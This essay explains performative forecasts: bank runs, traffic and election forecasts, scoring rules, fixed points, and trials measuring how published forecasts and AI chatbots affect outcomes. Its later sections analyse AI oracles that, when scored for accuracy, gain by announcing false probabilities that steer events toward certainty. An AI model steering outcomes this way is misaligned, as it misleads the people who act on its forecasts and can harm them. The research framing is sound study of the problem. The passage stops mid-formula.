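# AI forecasts that influence their own outcomes: how to obtain them and how to judge them

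## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast is performative if publishing it changes the probability of the event it describes. Economists, sociologists and philosophers have argued about such forecasts for roughly a century, mostly those about prices, elections and banks. Computer scientists took up the subject in 2020 because lenders, schools and drivers now act on predictions from machine-learning systems. Most forecasts of natural events are not performative. For example, predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. The sociologist Robert Merton used this example in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the essay that gave the best-known kind of performative forecast its name.

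Merton's main illustration was a bank run. His invented Last National Bank is solvent and flourishing in 1932 when a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors. In Biggs's (2011) account of the run in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, the first depositor believes the bank is insolvent and withdraws, the second sees the withdrawal, comes to believe the same and withdraws too, and so on until the bank fails. A published forecast of the failure would work the same way. It would be self-fulfilling, meaning that it comes true because people act on it.

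A self-defeating forecast is one whose announcement makes it wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation system that tells drivers the fastest route home from a concert. So many of them take it that the road becomes congested. Mises gives a financial example in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*. If people hear in May that a boom will last until December, they try to sell before December, and the boom ends early. Sometimes forecasters want their forecasts to fail. Some US school districts, for example, predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that they can help those pupils graduate.

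Causation is clear in Merton's bank example because the example is fictional, but it is harder to establish in real cases. In September 1927 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) stated in a cotton report that prices would probably decline over the next few months. Time magazine reported a near-panic on the cotton exchanges, and prices did fall. Congress believed that the forecast had caused the drop, as Townsend (1987) recounts in *This Was a High-Powered Instrument That Sent its Projectile to the Vitals*, and in 1929 it passed a law against publishing cotton price forecasts. The ban stood until the 2008 Farm Bill, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *U.S. Cotton Prices and the World Cotton Market*. The panic suggests that the report moved prices for at least a few days. But the department had based its forecast on the size of the crop and the usual relation between supply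 and price, so prices might have fallen over the following months even if it had published nothing. Biggs's test is whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome, and nobody knows whether it would have for cotton in 1927.

A forecast can also change the record of an event without changing the event itself. In *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, King and Mertens describe software that predicts where crime will be high. Police send extra patrols there, the patrols notice more offences, and the recorded crime rate rises even if people in the area behave exactly as before. King and Mertens call such mistakes "errors without error signals", because the prediction matches the data and nobody has a reason to investigate.

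### Scoring a probability

Most of the forecasts that matter here are probabilities, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. One day's weather cannot show whether that number was right, so people who track forecasts use scoring rules, which turn the stated probability and the outcome into a penalty. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who says 70% gets 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. The logarithmic score, written as a penalty, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Lower is better for both. The logarithmic score is much harsher on misplaced certainty. Someone who says 100% and is wrong gets an infinite penalty, compared with a Brier score of 1.

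Suppose that the true chance of rain is 70% and that the forecaster knows it. The forecaster can still announce any number. These are the average penalties for four choices:

| Announced chance of rain | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite |

Honest reporting gives the best average score under both rules. To see this for the Brier score, let t be the true probability and q the announced one. The average score is t(1 − q)² + (1 − t)q², which equals (q − t)² + t(1 − t). The second term, 0.21 in this case, is the penalty due to the event's uncertainty, and it is the same whatever q is. The first term is the added penalty for announcing a probability other than t, and it is zero only when q = t. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better average score than the honest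 one, and strictly proper if every other report does worse.

Calibration is a different standard, which compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies over many forecasts. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, they happen 70% of the time. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) treats calibration as the basic test of validity for a probabilistic forecast, but passing it takes little knowledge. In a town where it rains on 70% of days, someone who forecasts a 70% chance of rain every morning is calibrated even if they know nothing about that day's weather. They would get a worse Brier score than a calibrated forecaster who could tell wet days from dry ones.

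The algebra above assumes that the chance of rain, t, stays at 70% whatever number the forecaster announces.

### The response function

For a performative forecast t is not fixed. The response function, f, is the rule that gives the event's true probability once people have heard the forecast: announce p, and the event then has probability f(p). A simple example is

f(p) = 0.7 + 0.25(p − 0.7).

Suppose a charity's appeal will either reach its target or fall short. Donors prefer to back an appeal that looks likely to succeed, so a low forecast puts some of them off. If the forecaster announces a probability p, the chance of success is 0.7 + 0.25 × (p − 0.7). An announcement of 70% is therefore accurate. An announcement of 30% reduces the chance of success to 60%, which is ten percentage points lower than if the forecaster had announced 70%, and the forecast is still 30 points too low. The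 0.25 measures the strength of the influence, so raising the announcement by four percentage points raises the true probability by one.

A forecast p is self-consistent if it is still correct after people have heard it, so that f(p) = p. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of f. In the example, 70% is the only fixed point.

Whether f slopes upward or downward depends on how people respond to the forecast. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, so f slopes upward. Drivers avoiding traffic are hermits, so f slopes downward. Suppose the chance of a jam on some road is 80% if no forecast is announced, and 0.8 − 0.6p if the radio announces a probability p. A forecast of 80% is correct if it is kept private,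 but announcing it keeps drivers away and lowers the chance to 32%. The self-consistent forecast is 50%, which would be wrong if it were kept private.

### Whether a public forecast can be correct

The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, thought this problem made economic forecasting impossible. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he argued in his 1928 thesis that any economic forecast published with authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome, and so would invalidate itself. Adjusting the forecast for this reaction would not help, because people would react to the adjusted forecast too, and so on without end.

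Two replies appeared in 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, distinguished private predictions, which have no effect because nobody else hears them, from public ones, and asked whether a public prediction could alter events and still come true. Herbert Simon asked the same about election polls. Some voters move towards the party that leads in the polls (the bandwagon effect) and some towards the party that trails (the underdog effect), as Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues define the terms in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon all concluded that at least one correct public forecast exists if the response is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

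Simon's argument can be shown on a square graph, with the announced probability along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side, both from 0 to 1. Every point on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right stands for a forecast that comes out exactly right. The response function is a line from the left edge of the square to the right edge. It starts on or above the diagonal, because no probability is below 0, and ends on or below it, because no probability is above 1. If the line has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. For the charity's appeal, the line rises from 0.525 to 0.775 and crosses the diagonal at 0.7. A more crooked line can cross several times, in which case several different forecasts would each come true.

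Repeated correction sometimes leads a forecaster to the self-consistent forecast, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. A forecaster who starts at 30% for the appeal sees that this forecast would make the chance 60%. Moving to 60% would make it 67.5%, and further corrections close in on 70%. Now suppose that drivers react more strongly than before, so that a forecast of p makes the chance of a jam 1 − p. Then 80% leads to 20%, which leads back to 80%, and the corrections never reach the self-consistent forecast of 50%. The philosopher Roger Buck took the theorem to depend on the corrections converging, and Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that he had misunderstood it. The endless regress that worried Morgenstern is real, but it comes from searching for the forecast by repeated correction.

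The 1954 result helps less with finding the self-consistent forecast than it seems to. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction. Palacio-Vera objects that their forecaster must know the whole response function, including how far the public will believe the announcement. A forecaster who understands the roads perfectly will still be wrong if they misjudge their own credibility. If only half as many drivers heed the radio, the chance of a jam becomes 0.8 − 0.3p, and the self-consistent forecast moves from 50% to about 62%.

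### When the response jumps

The guarantee fails if the response is not continuous. Suppose a regulator rescues a troubled bank whenever the published probability of failure is 50% or more. The bank has a 20% chance of failing with a rescue and an 80% chance without one. Any forecast of 50% or more therefore makes the true probability 20%, and any lower forecast makes it 80%, so no published forecast can be accurate. In the drawing, the response stays at 0.8 until the halfway point, where it jumps down to 0.2 without touching the diagonal. The best available forecasts, at or just below 50%, miss by about 30 percentage points.

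Officials and firms often act on thresholds, so this case is not rare. Small jumps, though, force only small errors on the forecaster. In an election, for example, the vote share moves in tiny steps because the number of voters is finite. The problem is worst for flat yes-or-no predictions, which allow no intermediate answer. If announcing "the bank will fail" brings a rescue and announcing "the bank will survive" prevents one, both statements are likely to be false. Later work found further limits. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in well-behaved model economies, unless the prediction draws on a very narrow class of data. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (2026) concludes that self-defeating reactions make prediction impossible in at least some cases.

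Perdomo proves that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated to within a small error, against a chosen collection of tests, however irregular the response to the forecast, even if it jumps. In the troubled bank example, suppose the forecaster tosses a coin to decide whether to announce 49% or 50%. At 49% the regulator does nothing and the bank has an 80% chance of failing; at 50% the regulator acts and the chance is 20%. Over many such banks, about half fail and the average forecast is 49.5%, so the record looks excellent when the two announcements are lumped together. But banks rated at 49% fail four times as often as banks rated at 50%, so the achievement is real but limited, and it doesn't help a depositor who reads one forecast about one bank.

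### Oracles

In AI safety research, an "oracle" is an AI system that only answers questions. It does not place trades, send messages or operate machines. People read its answers and decide what to do. Oracles are attractive because they seem easier to control than systems that act on their own.

An oracle's answers still affect the world through the people who read them. Suppose a finance ministry asks an oracle how likely a certain bank is to fail by Friday, and the oracle answers 30%. Ministers may then guarantee the deposits, making the bank safer than the answer implied. Or the figure may leak, depositors may panic, and the bank may fail. How the outcome responds to the forecast depends on the audience as much as on the bank, so the same answer can be self-defeating with one audience and self-fulfilling with another. Cutting the oracle off from the internet would not prevent this, because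 the ministry asked the question in order to act on the answer. The oracle would have no influence if nobody acted on its answers, but then it would be of little use.

A forecast can influence its outcome even if the oracle has no goals. In the charity example, announcing 30% puts donors off however the forecaster chose the number. Steering goes further, because the oracle chooses a forecast for its effect on the event. That possibility becomes pressing once developers reward an oracle for accuracy. Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* considers an oracle that maximises a strictly proper scoring rule while its predictions can influence the world. The usual guarantee that honesty scores best does not cover this oracle, because the proof held t fixed while q varied, and here t changes with q.

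## Finding out whether a forecast affects the outcome, and by how much

Anyone who relies on an influential forecaster needs at least a rough idea of the response function. They can work out some of it on paper by listing the people who will read the forecast and what each of them could do about it, then asking whether any of those actions could affect the event before the forecast period ends. If none could, the response function is flat and ordinary scoring works.

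### Who reads it and what they can do

Four familiar forecasts give quite different results:

| Forecast | Readers | What they can do | Could it reach the event in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain tomorrow | The public, farmers | Carry umbrellas, harvest early | No |
| A traffic jam this evening | Drivers | Take another road, leave later | Yes, within minutes |
| A candidate's chance of winning next month | Voters, donors, campaign staff | Vote or stay at home, give money, move staff | Possibly, until the polls close |
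| Inflation two years from now | Firms, unions, traders, the central bank | Set prices and wages, trade bonds, change interest rates | Yes, over months |

A forecast of rain doesn't affect whether it rains. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on performative prediction, notes that feedback loops are less common in weather prediction than in medical diagnosis or product recommendation. But even for weather, the answer depends on exactly what is being forecast. A forecast of a hurricane's landfall is not performative, because nobody can stop the storm from reaching the coast, but a forecast of the number of deaths is, because people can evacuate.

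The central bank's case is harder because the bank also reads and acts on its own forecasts. Most central banks publish forecasts, partly to guide market expectations, as Panetta (2025), the governor of the Bank of Italy, explained in *Monetary policy and macroeconomic forecasts*. If firms and unions believe a forecast of 2% inflation, they set prices and wages accordingly, which helps the forecast come true. A forecast of 4% may make 4% inflation less likely, because the bank would probably raise interest rates to prevent it. A single forecast can be self-fulfilling through firms' decisions and self-defeating through the bank's, and a list of readers does not show which effect is larger.

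When a forecast affects an outcome in public services, it often does so through one official. Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, describe an employment office where caseworkers see each person's predicted risk of long-term unemployment and decide who gets a place on a training course. The forecast can affect the person's job prospects only if the caseworker takes notice of it, the decision changes who gets trained, and the training works. Evaluators can check each step separately. Zezulka and Genin contrast such effects on individuals with effects on whole populations, as when people read an epidemic forecast and stay at home. Effects on populations are usually harder to anticipate.

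### Why past records rarely settle it

A list of the people who read a forecast can show that it could have affected the outcome, but not by how much. Comparing old forecasts with what happened afterwards usually doesn't show this either. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) explains why with the example of a lender. A model predicts each applicant's risk of default from facts such as income and debt. The lender charges risky applicants more interest, and the higher payments may push some of them into default. But income and debt also affect default directly. Applicants with the same facts always get the same forecast, so the lender never sees how similar people would have done with a different one.

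Suppose the lender has three groups of applicants, with forecasts of 10%, 30% and 50%, and that they default at exactly those rates. Perhaps their finances explain everything, or perhaps their finances explain half of each figure and the interest rate, which the lender sets based on the forecast, explains the other half. Both explanations fit the records perfectly, so the lender's perfect calibration can't show which is right. Their predictions differ only for cases that never occurred. If the lender had given someone in the riskiest group a forecast of 10%, that person's chance of default would have stayed at 50% under the first explanation but fallen to 30% under the second.

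Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that if the forecast is a fixed function of the recorded facts, the data alone cannot identify its effect on the outcome, however many cases there are. This does no harm until the lender replaces the model. An analyst who ignores the effect will then misjudge default rates by the strength of the effect times the gap between the old and new forecasts. In the example the strength is 0.5, so if the new forecasts differ from the old ones by 20 points, the analyst will be wrong by 10 points.

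Financial data have the same problem. In *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Ecker, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the answers that an AI platform gave to investors. The overall tone of the answers correlated with same-day abnormal returns, meaning price changes beyond those an analyst would normally expect. The answers may have influenced traders, but good news about a company would both make the answers more positive and raise the share price, even if nobody had read them. Ecker and colleagues rightly call their evidence descriptive.

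In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove limits on how well a model can generalise from people who have already reacted to it. They conclude that the more a model affects its data, the less it can learn from that data. In their worst case, an app's existing users fulfil its predictions while the wider population defies them, so a developer who looked only at existing users would think the predictions were very accurate.

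### When existing data are enough

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found three conditions under which an analyst can recover a forecast's effect on the outcome from ordinary records. All three require the organisation to have stored its forecasts alongside the facts and the outcomes.

The simplest way to measure a forecast's effect on the outcome is to use randomness in the forecast. A lender might add random noise to its forecasts to protect applicants' privacy. Applicants with the same finances would then get different forecasts, and the difference in their default rates would show the forecast's effect. The comparison covers only forecasts that the noise could have produced, so noise that never exceeds five points reveals little about the effect of a 40-point change.

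Without randomness, an analyst can sometimes detect a forecast's effect from the forecast's shape. Suppose that debt on its own raises the default rate in a straight line, but the lender's forecasts rise more and more steeply as debt grows. If actual defaults also follow a curve, the forecast must have caused it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call such a model overparameterised, because it is more complex than the relationship it describes. The analyst must assume that the underlying relationship is a straight line and that the forecast's effect adds to the effect of debt, and the records can't confirm either assumption.

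When a forecast takes only a few values, such as "high risk" and "low risk", researchers can also estimate its effect by comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off. These applicants are nearly identical but get different labels, so if defaults jump at the cut-off, the label is the likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It works if nothing else changes abruptly at the same point, and it measures the effect only on people near the cut-off. Extending the result to everyone else again requires assuming that the effects are additive.

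Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these ideas on US Census income data, to which they added simulated performative effects. When one of the conditions held, standard machine-learning methods that used the old forecast as an extra input could predict outcomes under a new model. When none held, adding the forecast made the predictions worse. The tests don't show how often a real lender or school meets these conditions, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend using the results for small, gradual changes to a model.

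### Withholding forecasts at random

The most direct test is to create the missing cases on purpose. The forecaster records a forecast for every case, then tosses a coin to decide whether to publish it. Apart from luck, the two groups of cases differ only in whether anyone saw the forecast, so a difference in how often the event happens measures the effect of publishing. (Developers can also use random withholding to reward an AI system, which is a separate purpose.)

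The test needs more cases than people tend to expect. For the charity appeals, suppose that a discouraging forecast lowers the chance of success from 70% to 60%. A common rule of thumb for the number of cases in each group is

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the base rate and d is the change to be detected. Here p(1 − p) is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and d² is 0.1² = 0.01, so each group needs about 336 appeals. The 16 comes from two conventional choices. The test should detect a true 10-point change 80% of the time (its power), and it should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time if there is no effect. The rule is approximate. A fuller calculation gives about 350 appeals per group for a fall to 60% and about 290 for a rise to 80%, because luck matters most when the chance is near 50%.

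Halving the size of an effect quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it. A 5-point change requires 1,344 cases per group, and a 1-point change requires 33,600. A finding of "no significant effect" from a test with 100 appeals in each group is therefore very weak evidence that the forecast has no effect.

The overall average can also hide an effect. If optimistic forecasts encourage donors and pessimistic ones put them off, publishing may change many results without changing the total number of successes. The forecaster should therefore record the withheld forecasts too, and compare the success rate for published forecasts of about 30% with the rate for withheld forecasts of about 30%, and likewise at other levels. Each comparison needs its own 336 cases per group.

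When the forecaster withholds a forecast, it also has to withhold it from everyone. Suppose a radio station gives a traffic forecast to half of its listeners. They avoid the main road, which clears it for everyone else. Comparing the two groups of drivers would miss this effect, because the uninformed ones benefit too. The station should instead toss a coin each evening to decide whether to broadcast the forecast to everybody or to nobody. At that rate, 672 cases would take about 22 months. The station should also tell listeners that a coin decides, because people may otherwise react to the silence itself. For example, if a ministry that normally publishes forecasts about banks suddenly publishes none for one of them, depositors may take that as bad news.

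Random withholding measures the difference between publishing a forecast and saying nothing, but not the whole response function. To measure the slope directly, meaning how much each extra point in the forecast changes the outcome, the forecaster would have to vary the number itself, for example by randomly publishing a figure five points too high or too low. Readers would then be acting on numbers that the forecaster did not believe, which is hard to justify unless they have agreed to it.

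### When withholding is unethical or impossible

Nobody should decide at random whether to issue a hurricane warning. For lenders, randomising forecasts would mean charging applicants random interest rates, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that regulation is an obstacle to this. They add that firms may refuse because random forecasts are worth less to their customers. A central bank would have too few forecasts to randomise. If it published four a year, collecting 672 cases would take 168 years.

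A partial substitute for randomising individual forecasts is often available. If an employment office has more suitable applicants than training places, it can draw lots for the last few places without reducing the number of people it helps. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that randomness in the decision works as well as randomness in the forecast, provided that the forecast affects the outcome only through that decision. With this lottery, every caseworker could see every score. An organisation that plans to introduce forecasts everywhere can instead choose at random which offices get them this year and which next year.

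Failing that, researchers look for accidents, such as a server outage or a programming error that shifts a published number for reasons unconnected with the event. Much of the evidence from markets comes from such accidents.

### Election forecasts and turnout

Researchers have randomised election forecasts, though only in invented races. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, first ran a survey experiment in which 4,151 Americans read about a made-up Senate race. Some people saw the preferred candidate's expected share of the vote, some saw her chance of winning, and some saw both. For the same polls, a 55% share of the vote corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. People who saw the 55% expected her to get 56.5% of the vote on average, while people who saw the 87% expected 64.6%.

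Westwood and colleagues then tested behaviour with a game. Each of 1,171 participants started with $15 and played five rounds. In each round they were randomly assigned to one of two teams and could pay $1 to vote. They were told that voting improved their team's chances. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a forecast of each team's chance of winning, which the researchers had picked at random. Compared with a 50% forecast, one that was 20 points higher or lower reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and one that was 40 points higher or lower reduced it by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2). Changes in the projected vote share had no detectable effect.

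This is good evidence that a lopsided probability can put people off voting when voting costs them something. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in a real election, where people have party loyalties and a sense of duty that random assignment to a team doesn't create. In the survey experiment, about 93% of people said they would vote, whichever type of forecast they saw. Westwood and colleagues also cite evidence from real elections, though it concerns polls rather than probability forecasts. Turnout in French overseas territories was 12 percentage points lower when they voted after exit polls had been released. In field experiments, telephone calls reporting a close race increased turnout among the people reached, but postcards had no detectable effect.

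A fall in turnout also need not change who wins, which is what the forecast is about. Suppose that 52% of potential voters support the leading candidate, that 60% of each side normally votes, and that a forecast gives the leader a 90% chance. If turnout falls by 6.9 points on both sides, the leader still wins by 52 to 48. If it falls only among the leader's supporters, the leader gets about 49% and loses. In the game, Westwood and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on which side was ahead. They suggest that forecasts may have hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016 because the sites publishing them had left-leaning audiences. That is plausible, but the evidence that Democrats were unusually confident that year, and that confident people vote less, is correlational.

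### Persuasion trials

Some larger trials have measured how much conversations with AI systems change people's opinions or donations. These trials did not measure the effects of forecasts, but they are relevant because many AI advisers explain their numbers at length, and the explanation may influence readers more than the number does.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, chatted with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points and elite competitive debaters by about 8. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI increased the average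 gift by 21.3 pence, and one with a professional canvasser increased it by 6.6 pence.

These effects mostly faded. Among the people whom Hackenburg and colleagues could survey again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they detected no effect on a new decision to donate. An event that depends on one quick decision is therefore easier to influence this way than one that depends on what people believe next year. The AI's advantage over humans seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. When the researchers restricted it to short messages at human typing speed, it did no better than coached debaters. An adviser that may only state a probability has much less opportunity to persuade than one that writes several paragraphs, so an organisation worried about steering has a reason to ask for only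 a probability.

How much an AI changes people's views also depends a lot on the setting. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Over eight weeks it moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. People who use a chatbot for recipes and emails may seldom raise the policy, whereas a persuasion trial guarantees that it comes up. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that the persuasive power found in studies has not carried over to the real world.

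None of these figures is an upper limit on the influence of forecasts, because a forecast can affect an outcome without changing anyone's opinion of the thing it describes. For example, a depositor who is sure that a bank is sound may still withdraw their money if a forecast of a bank run makes them expect others to withdraw.

### Markets and central banks

House prices provide some of the clearest field evidence that a computed forecast can affect the outcome it predicts. Zillow, an American property website, publishes an estimate of each home's sale price, called the Zestimate, which both sellers and buyers can see. The estimate and the price normally rise together because both depend on the house, but when Zillow updates its algorithm, the estimate changes while the house stays the same. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, used these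 updates and found that listings and sales responded significantly. Yu, in *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source*, examined 120,482 sales around Philadelphia between 2017 and 2019 and also found that sale prices responded to outside shocks to the estimate. Yu argues that the estimate helps buyers and sellers agree, and that they rely on it more when their private information leads them to disagree widely.

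Zillow feeds new listings and sales back into its estimates, so an error could in principle perpetuate itself. Fu and colleagues conclude that it dies out because each stage passes on only part of the error. For example, if each dollar of error in the estimate moved the sale price by 25 cents (an invented figure), an estimate $10,000 too high would add $2,500 to the price. If the next estimate carried over all of that, it would add $625 to the next price. The disturbance to the housing market from the US emergency declaration of March 2020 faded within a few months, which fits this account.

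An error on the night of the 2018 US midterm elections may show a market reacting quickly to a forecast. The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts, and at about 8:15 p.m. its live forecast gave Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. According to Westwood and colleagues, Republicans' odds on the betting market PredictIt then rose above 50%, and US government bond yields briefly rose by 2 to 4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Little else happening at the time could explain the movement. But traders could see the same partial counts, so some may have made the same mistake without looking at the forecast.

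Researchers have used outages to measure how AI chatbots affect share trading. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied eight ChatGPT outages during trading hours in 2023 and found that trading fell significantly. The fall was equivalent to about 10% of average volume, as Chong reports in *Generative AI and the stock market*. It became marked only after about half an hour, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information and not to place orders. He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, compared each of 21 outages in 2023 and 2024 with the same times of day on the previous five trading days. Trading by small investors fell by 5.6% and price volatility by 9%. Share prices also moved together less, which He takes as a sign that ChatGPT normally pushes small investors towards the same view.

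The two outage studies reach different conclusions about whether this influence is healthy. Cheng and colleagues interpret the calmer prices during outages as a sign that fewer informed people were trading, and find that AI-assisted trading makes prices more informative in the long run. In the other study, He finds that the selling ChatGPT encourages tends to overshoot and then reverse. Both studies are good evidence that access to a chatbot changes trading, but they don't isolate the effect of a forecast. An outage removes everything that ChatGPT does for investors, including summarising company reports and explaining jargon, and neither team could see what people had asked or what ChatGPT had answered.

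There is even less evidence for central banks. Beretta, Dianova and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based forecasting and market expectations*, consider what might happen if much of the public based its expectations about monetary policy on widely available AI forecasts. If the forecasts led enough people to expect a rate cut, a central bank might find it damaging to disappoint them, and the forecasts would help bring about the cut. Beretta and colleagues suggest eight strategies that central banks could adopt in response. Their model is conceptual, and they do not estimate how often or how strongly AI forecasts affect policy.

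## Why scoring for accuracy can reward steering

The algebra for the Brier score still works when the forecast affects the event. The true probability is now f(p) instead of a fixed t, so a forecaster who announces p can expect a penalty of

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The first term is the squared error, which is zero for a self-consistent forecast. The second is the penalty due to the event's uncertainty. It is largest, at 0.25, when the event has a 50% chance, and it shrinks to zero as the event becomes certain to happen or certain not to. A weather forecaster can reduce only the first term, but a forecaster with influence can also reduce the second by making the outcome more certain.

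In the charity example, f(p) = 0.7 + 0.25(p − 0.7). Announcing the self-consistent 70% incurs a penalty of 0.210, all of it from uncertainty. Announcing 80% raises the chance of success to 72.5%. The forecast is then 7.5 points too high, which adds 0.006, but the uncertainty term falls to 0.199. The total is 0.205, so the wrong forecast gets a better score than the correct one. The penalty is lowest at 80%, and rises back to 0.210 at 90% and to 0.225 at 100%.

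A slight exaggeration adds little to the penalty for error. Moving from 70% to 71% adds about 0.00006 for error, because squaring a small number makes it much smaller, and removes about 0.001 for uncertainty, nearly 18 times as much. Each further point adds more error than the last, until at 80% the error added by another point equals the uncertainty it removes.

The best announcement depends heavily on the strength of the influence, meaning the slope of f. These are the results for an appeal whose self-consistent forecast is 70%:

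| Strength of influence | Best announcement | Resulting chance of success | Penalty (0.210 for announcing 70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72.5% | 70.25% | 0.2095 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 72.5% | 0.205 |
| 0.375 | 100% | 81.25% | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 85% | 0.150 |

When the forecast's influence on the outcome has a strength of 0.1, the forecaster gains almost nothing by steering, but at 0.5 the lowest-penalty forecast claims certainty about an outcome that is still uncertain, and it cuts the penalty by more than a quarter.

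### Which way the forecast moves the event

The Brier score rewards certainty in either direction, whether or not anyone wants the event. Suppose the influence is 0.25 and the self-consistent forecast of a bank's failure is 40%. Announcing 35% gives the best expected score and makes failure slightly less likely. For a second bank with a self-consistent forecast of 60%, the best announcement is 65%, which makes failure slightly more likely. With an influence of 0.5, the best announcement for the second bank is 100%, which raises its chance of failure to 80%.

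If f slopes downward, the forecaster makes a likely event more likely by understating its chance. On the road where only some drivers heed the radio, the chance of a jam was 0.8 − 0.3p and the self-consistent forecast was 61.5%. The announcement with the best expected score is 59.4%, which attracts a few more drivers and makes a jam 62.2% likely.

Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) warns that steering of this kind could make the world more predictable while worsening inflation, crime and healthcare. In the worst case it could threaten human survival, because dead people are easier to predict than living ones. The stakes in the small examples here are far lower, but the forecaster has the same incentive.

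### A condition that is easy to forget

The honesty guarantee has always depended on the forecaster having no influence on the outcome. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that the AI pioneer John McCarthy listed this among his assumptions in a 1956 paper on scoring. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), on how to reward advisers, also requires that the adviser's report not change the probabilities of the outcome used to score it, a condition it calls "action-neutrality". But *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) introduces the guarantee without the condition.

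The omission matters because researchers now train language models on these scores. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares proper scoring rules as training rewards, and *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes using the negative Brier score as a reward. The second paper also warns that models trained for long enough may drift towards forecasts of 0% or 100%. That drift isn't evidence of steering, though it resembles the false certainty in the table, because overtraining can produce extreme forecasts even when nobody reads them. The results below assume a forecaster that knows its own influence and maximises its expected score. They don't establish whether real training produces a system that exploits its influence.

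### Why the best forecast is almost never self-consistent

Other proper scoring rules have the same problem. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, consider the average score an honest forecaster would get at each true probability, with higher scores being better. For every strictly proper rule, the graph of this score is convex, curving upward like a bowl. The score is therefore highest at a probability of 0, 1 or both, and a forecaster who can influence the event can gain by moving its probability towards whichever scores highest.

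Oesterheld and colleagues first show that, for any strictly proper scoring rule and any self-consistent forecast strictly between 0% and 100%, there is a response function under which another forecast scores better. The response function can even dampen the forecast's influence, so that only one self-consistent forecast exists.

They then show that such cases are typical. If the response function is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, then with probability 1 the score-maximising forecast is not self-consistent, unless it is exactly 0% or 100%. For a yes-or-no event, a self-consistent forecast between those extremes can maximise the score only if the response function or the honest score is flat at that point. Where the response function is flat, a small change in the forecast has almost no effect on the event's probability. Under the Brier score, the honest score is flat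 at 50%, where making the event slightly more certain brings almost no gain. A randomly drawn function has zero probability of meeting either condition exactly.

"Almost never" describes how often the best forecast is wrong, not how wrong it is. If the influence on the charity appeal were 0.01, the best announcement would be 70.2%, and the error would be too small to notice.

### How large the error can be

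Oesterheld and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error. For a yes-or-no event it is

error ≤ strength of influence × (slope of the honest score ÷ its curvature).

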